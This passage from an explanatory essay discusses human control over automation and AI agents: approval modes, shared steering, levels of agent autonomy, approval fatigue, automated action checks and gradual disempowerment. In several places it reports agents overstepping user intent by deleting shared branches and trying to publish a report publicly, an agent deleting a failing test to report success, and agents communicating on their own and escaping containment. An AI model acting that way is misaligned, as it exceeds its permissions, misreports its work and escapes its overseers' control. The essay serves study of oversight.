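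The pattern may also make people lose track of who controls what. They may rely too much on the system's interpretation and step in late, because the system filters the detections and proposes an interpretation of them before people choose an action. The view of unfiltered data at the second stage is meant to counter this, but it helps only if people have the time and a reason to look.

For critical actions, van Tuijn and colleagues describe a "human-approved" mode in which the system waits either for explicit approval or for a visible countdown to run out. The countdown is a weaker safeguard because if the operator is dealing with another boat when it ends, the system goes ahead with an action that nobody has approved.

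Suppose an operator misses one countdown in 20 and the system proposes 40 critical actions in a mission. On average, the system would carry out two actions that no one had considered. If it needed explicit approval, those two actions would be late or would not happen. A late warning shot is usually less harmful than one fired without human review, but a late turn away from a collision may be more harmful than an unreviewed one, so designers sometimes give the machine priority in that kind of emergency.

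The operators can also set the modes before the mission and lock some tasks so that they always require approval. The lock prevents operators from changing a safeguard under pressure. But whoever prepares the mission then restricts whoever supervises it, so the lock needs to suit events at sea that may differ from the plan.

### Two sets of hands on one wheel

In the naval design, the person and the system act at different moments, but in some cars both steer at the same time. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes Levels 1 and 2 of driving automation as shared control. One way to share control is to have an electric motor turn the steering wheel towards the angle the software has calculated. The driver can feel this force and go along with it or push against it.

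With this form of sharing, the driver learns what the car is trying to do without looking at a screen or reading a message, and can correct it immediately. Neither side has to hand over control.

Its weakness appears when the driver and the software have chosen different manoeuvres. Suppose each pushes harder the further the wheel is from the angle they want. If they push equally hard for each degree, and the forces from the road are left aside, the wheel settles halfway between the two angles:

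| Situation | The driver's angle | The software's angle | Where the wheel settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the same bend | 10° right | 6° right | 8° right |
| An obstacle ahead, which the driver wants to pass on the right and the software on the left | 10° right | 10° left | Straight ahead |

In the bend, the driver and the automation agree on the manoeuvre and differ slightly in how to carry it out, so a compromise works well. At the obstacle, either choice alone would have avoided a collision, but the compromise steers the car into the obstacle.

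A weaker motor reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the motor pushes half as hard as the driver for each degree, the wheel settles at about 3° to the right, which may still not be enough to clear the obstacle. The driver can push harder, but must first realise that the wheel is resisting because the automation has chosen a different manoeuvre. In the half-second this takes, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 7 metres.

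Drivers can communicate a steering angle (level 1) well through force on the wheel, but a plan (levels 2 and 3) poorly. The motor can detect a push to the right, but not whether the driver wants a little more room around an obstacle or wants to pass it on the other side.

Calvert discusses a standard for human control under which a system must respond to people's reasons and intentions, and someone must be able to control it and answer for it. A steering motor that reacts only to the force of the driver's hands has no direct information about the driver's intentions.

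Designers can give drivers another way to express their intention. For example, a car can stop resisting a lane change when the driver uses the indicator, so the manoeuvre is decided before the steering begins. A sudden swerve leaves no time to signal, so either the driver or the system has to give way completely. A motor that stops pushing when it detects strong resistance leaves the choice to the driver. A system that takes over entirely may be better if the driver has reacted too late, but either approach is safer than averaging the two steering inputs.

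The same problem could arise in surgery. Calvert describes robotic assistants that constrain or correct a surgeon's movements. They can steady the surgeon's hand along an agreed line, but if the surgeon has decided to cut elsewhere, the correction works against the new plan.

### A worked design for the direct route

The direct-route assistant from the Swedish workshop is simple enough to set out decision by decision in a table. The table keeps the workshop's division of work and its estimates of 30 minutes and 10 seconds. The rule for interrupting the controller follows Nylin and colleagues, and the rule for conflicts follows Veyrié and colleagues. The other entries are one reasonable way to complete the design.

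| Decision | Control level | Who decides | What they see | How long they have | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a shorter flight a goal here? | 5. Effects | Controller | The planned and direct routes | Several minutes after take-off | Controller |
| Should the assistant look for an opening? | 3. Generic | Controller | A dialogue with the flight and the task | Several minutes after take-off | Controller, who can cancel at any time |
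| Is the route clear of restricted areas? | 2. Implementation | Assistant | The restricted-area tool | Repeated checks for up to 30 minutes | Controller, who can use the same tool |
| Is this a good time to interrupt? | 4. Values | Assistant, within limits set by the controller | The controller's workload and the remaining benefit | Until the benefit is too small | Assistant; if it does not ask, the flight keeps its planned route |
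| Is the route free of conflicts? | 2. Implementation | Controller | The conflict tool, open at the new route | About 10 seconds for the check, with several minutes to begin it | Controller; without an answer, the flight keeps its planned route |
| Has the situation become a conflict? | 6. Frames | Controller | The radar picture and the conflict tool | Until the aircraft need new instructions | Controller, who takes over the whole task |
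| Does the aircraft turn now? | 1. Physical | Pilot, after the controller's instruction | The cockpit instruments | Seconds | Pilot, who can refuse an unsafe turn; a TCAS command comes first |

The assistant has the final say in only one row, where the worst result is a longer flight. A controller who finds that the assistant asks too rarely can change the limits.

The controller can have several minutes to respond because waiting adds little distance to the flight. Suppose the aircraft flies 7.5 nautical miles a minute and the direct route requires a turn of 10 degrees. Over a long flight, each minute of delay adds about 7.5 × (1 − cos 10°), or 0.11 nautical miles, so a five-minute wait adds only slightly more than half a nautical mile. A five-second countdown would therefore pressure the controller for almost no benefit.

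The arrangement can also save attention. If a controller would otherwise check a flight's route every two minutes for half an hour, at 10 seconds a check, the checks would take 150 seconds. Delegating the task to the assistant might take 5 seconds, and checking the result another 10. For six such flights an hour, that is 90 seconds of work instead of 15 minutes.

The 10-second figure is an estimate from people looking at one prepared scenario. A controller who delegated the task half an hour ago may have forgotten the flight, and the traffic around it will have changed. The dialogue could repeat the original instruction and highlight aircraft near the new route so the controller can reassess the situation before approving the turn.

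## Directing AI agents: approving steps or setting goals

The direct-route assistant has one task and only a few ways to carry it out. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, searching the web or sending messages. Its user can give it almost any task in ordinary language, and has to decide how closely to supervise it. Approving every action lets the user control the details, but takes up their attention and limits them to small decisions. Setting only a goal frees that attention, but the outcome depends on how the agent interprets the goal.

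### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles that a user can have. Its running example is an agent that helps to produce a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The framework does not refer to the six control levels, but its roles match them roughly like this:

| Role | What the agent does | What the user can do | Where the user still decides |
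|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plan and direct all the work | All six levels |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edit the plan, divide up the tasks and take over at any time | Levels 3 to 6, and levels 1 and 2 in the tasks the user keeps |
| Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for advice | State preferences and request changes, but not take over | Levels 4 to 6, with some influence at level 3 |
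| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supply passwords, and approve or reject particular actions | Level 5 at the start, then single decisions, mostly at level 2 |
| Observer | Makes every decision after the first request | Read the activity log and switch the agent off | Level 5 at the start, then only whether to stop |

The approver makes an odd mixture of high-level and low-level decisions, choosing the goal at the start and later approving or rejecting single actions, but has little say in the plan that connects them. In the example, the agent shows the approver its plan for information only, while a consultant can ask for changes.

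The framework treats an agent's autonomy as a design choice separate from its ability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on simple tasks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles, which it credits to Feng and colleagues, to help sort companies' own agents by risk, with stricter governance for those with more autonomy.

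Requiring approval can make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself, and another can do the same once its user clicks "approve". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats their risks as similar, and raises the question of how designers can keep users from approving actions without thinking.

### What approving every step achieves

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session contains about four instructions, each setting off around ten actions on average. If every action needed approval, four instructions would lead to about 40 more decisions. Someone making them all would have a low fan-out and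 little time to consider the work as a whole.

Users approve 97 per cent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure does not prove that people are careless. To test how well people check the requests, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

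Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. But the decline within sessions suggests that people review requests less carefully after approving many of them.

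Users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of single actions, so they seem to use their judgement much more at level 3 than at level 2. But the higher rate does not show that they are better at spotting danger in plans, because they may reject a plan when they just want something else.

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the requests with an automated check by default on several of its paid plans. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. It stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. People who were approving almost everything lose little real control through this change, but those who check carefully do lose some. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the change "arguably a regression" for such users, and the company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to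 live systems.

Lundberg has also written about human oversight of AI. His Linköping University page, *Jonas Lundberg*, lists an article with Magnus Bång, *The AGI power dilemma and the illusion of safety with humans in the loop*, in a volume of the journal *Safety Science* dated 2027. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The approval experiment shows one way a human in the loop could create an illusion of safety. A company can truthfully report that a person approved every action, even though that person would have approved most of the dangerous ones too.

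### How experienced users supervise

Frequent users of an agent tend to stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with about 750 sessions.

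Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from checking actions beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because they can prevent a mistake by refusing the action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start. A user who never interrupts may be watching closely or not at all, and the data don't measure which.

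Users and the agent stop work for different reasons. In a sample of interruptions, 32 per cent of users supplied missing technical information or corrections, while only 5 per cent changed what they wanted. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of its stops). Users' chances to decide at level 3 therefore depend partly on whether the agent asks. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but it may not have asked at the right moments.

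Across whole sessions, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do (the approach and what counts as finished, roughly levels 3 to 5) and 20 per cent of those about how to do it (levels 1 and 2). The agent took about eight actions per instruction when users made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when the agent made most of the decisions about what to do. The tasks may also have differed, so the difference may not be due only to users giving up more of the planning.

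RISE, a Swedish research institute, found that a system of agents got stuck in loops when every step required full validation. RISE researcher Laurynas Adomaitis recommends accepting code that is 95 per cent correct and letting the system fix the rest later. RISE argues that people's attention should be free for interpreting the context, weighing risks and taking responsibility for the direction of the work. This approach suits code that can be repaired, but not actions that can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a customer.

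### What a goal leaves open

A user who gives an AI agent a task can also end up letting it judge the result. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) separates execution from "cognitive governance", which includes choosing the goal and the standard for success, and deciding when to stop and whether to accept the result. A user who asks an agent to "shorten this report to ten pages" keeps most of the governance, while one who asks it to "improve this report until it's good" also lets the agent choose the standard and the stopping point.

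Even a clear-sounding request can leave out something important. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from incidents at Anthropic. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent set out to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

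In both cases, the agent pursued the user's goal and filled in a detail at level 2. A person who approved each step might have caught the error, though the experiment with the testers suggests that many would not. In one early test, the automated check also missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

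When users set everything up beforehand, they have to anticipate such misunderstandings. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes five levels of permitted autonomy. At the fourth, people specify goals, success criteria and limits, then stop supervising individual steps. Failures at this level come from errors in the design rather than mistakes in execution. This level requires more of the user's attention at the start and less during the work.

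Developers can also give the agent more freedom to work out what people mean. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes "intention-based control", in which a system does what people probably want, and "delegated control", in which it acts on what it believes they would approve of, without waiting for a command. This freedom can prevent harm from following a badly worded request. But an agent that leaves the shared branches alone because it assumes the user didn't mean to include them is making a decision for the user, and its assumption is sometimes wrong.

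### Control as setting and achieving goals

If people can give up so many decisions and still get what they want, it is unclear when they have lost control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not guaranteed, and to reliably achieve them. The last column of the table applies the four requirements of this definition to someone directing an agent.

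| Requirement | Meaning | How the user might lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Being able to choose goals and change them later | The agent finishes before the user can change the request |
| A working control loop | Sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, again and again | The activity log grows faster than the user can read it |
| Requisite variety | Having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way | A small correction is needed, but the user has only an off switch |
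| Goal alignment | The goals of the parts fit the overall goal and each other | An agent deletes a failing test so that it can report success |

Under this definition, people can control what they care about without controlling the AI system. A passenger who reaches the right address on time has achieved their goal even if they never touched the wheel. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may stop them from achieving their goals. Chin and colleagues therefore think AI far below superhuman ability can already cause a loss of control.

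They also argue that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower, less crucial level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius made a similar argument about steering drones.

### When a failure below spreads upwards

Chin and colleagues do not claim that higher levels are always safe. Their list of ways to lose control includes "failure propagation", in which people who cannot reset their operational goals become unable to change other goals. They also give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he or she cannot cook. Without an alternative, such as a neighbour who cooks, the missing skill defeats the farmer's higher goal of eating, and control over the crop is of little use.

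The same condition distinguishes the rail case from the air traffic case. Swedish train dispatchers can give up setting routes by hand because they can still change the plan in STEG. In the British flight planning failure, the loss at the lowest level of control affected the highest level because staff had no adequate substitute for the automation.

Data on coding agents allow a rough test of the claim. People who cannot program have little control over how an agent writes code, so if that control were essential, they should succeed much less often than software professionals. Among sessions that produced code, 29 per cent of those run by people in other occupations ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 34 per cent for people in software-related jobs. Anthropic found no large disadvantage in any of the ten largest occupational groups.

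Knowledge of the subject mattered more. An accountant who has never programmed may know exactly which rules a script must follow and notice when it breaks one. Users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as novices at the task reached firm success in 15 per cent of sessions, while those with at least intermediate knowledge did so in 28 to 33 per cent. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for other users.

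These results support Chin and colleagues' distinction, but they suggest that people can do without control over the code only if they know enough to judge the result and redirect the agent. An AI model rated both knowledge and success by reading the sessions, so it might have rated users as more expert because their sessions went well. A program that passes its tests today may also contain a security flaw that its owner cannot find or fix next year. The loss of low-level control would then undermine the owner's higher-level goals, even though the session had counted as a success.

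### Gradual disempowerment

Each decision to delegate may be sensible, but many together could leave people with less influence over the decisions they meant to keep. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) described this possibility for whole societies. As Chin and colleagues summarise their argument, incentives within the economy, culture and states could cause each to drift away from human preferences, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

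A state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a practical reason to listen to them. That reason weakens if AI does most of the work and the companies that run it pay most of the tax. Citizens may still have the right to vote, but they would have less bargaining power.

Delegation can also do this on a smaller scale, inside an organisation. Suppose a town council lets agents draft its annual budget. In the first year, experienced staff check every line, and the delegation frees time for decisions about goals. Ten years later, those staff have retired and nobody has learned to draft a budget by hand. The council still has the legal right to set other priorities, but it lacks the knowledge to do so, and in practice it chooses among the agents' drafts.

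*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a vicious cycle in which people voluntarily give AI more and more power, and presents it as the likely course even if each system does what its user and developer want. If so, aligning each agent with its own user is not enough to prevent the cycle. A thousand companies could each direct their agents successfully and still, by competing, produce an economy that none of their owners would have chosen.

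Where institutions focus their attention may make the problem worse. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that institutions favour visible crises over hidden structural risks, and that this can gradually remove people from decisions about resources. The council in the example would probably meet urgently about a budget error but might never discuss whether its staff could still write a budget.

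The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that more automation need not mean less human control. According to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), he treats the two as separate dimensions and recommends that designers often aim for high levels of both. STEG, an example from the railways, shows that this combination is possible, but not that companies will choose it when competitors can save money by leaving people out.

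Gradual disempowerment is a prediction about whole societies over decades, so data from individual sessions can neither confirm nor refute it. The finding that users still make 70 per cent of the planning decisions covers only seven months. It would be more worrying if this share fell year after year, or if people could not take decisions back when they wanted to. Kulveit and colleagues also propose estimating how much influence people have lost, so that societies can respond before the loss is hard to reverse.

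### Where the comparison with traffic control fails

A drone's limits leave little to interpret, since it is either inside a geofence or outside. An AI agent receives much of its task in words, and it can reinterpret those words while it works. The drone makes decisions at control levels 1 and 2 within a frame that people have fixed, while an agent may decide what kind of problem it faces (level 6) and which of the user's goals matters most (level 4).

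The person can therefore lose freedom at the level they tried to keep. A user who stops approving an agent's actions may find that the agent has also changed the plan or replaced the goal with an easier one. By contrast, a controller who stops steering drones still decides how to plan the traffic.

AI agents also partly reverse the problem of missing commands. The British signallers' automation could produce too few outcomes, while an agent that can run code and use the internet can produce outcomes that nobody listed. Anthropic reports that one agent at the company tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after the report failed to upload to an internal drive. The automated check stopped it. *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) describes an episode at OpenAI in which agents found their own ways to communicate and eventually acted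 outside the closed environments meant to contain them.

These differences also make fan-out harder to calculate. Olsen and Goodrich's simple robot stops when it reaches a tree, so its user can see that it needs help. An agent that has misunderstood its task may keep producing plausible work. Its neglect time could appear to be hours even if its work stopped being useful after ten minutes. Ten such agents could look easy to supervise because none of them asks for help.

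Fixed limits still help, since they do not require the agent to understand what the user wants. Claude Code's automated check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Like a geofence, such a rule blocks some legitimate actions and covers only the dangers that someone thought to list.
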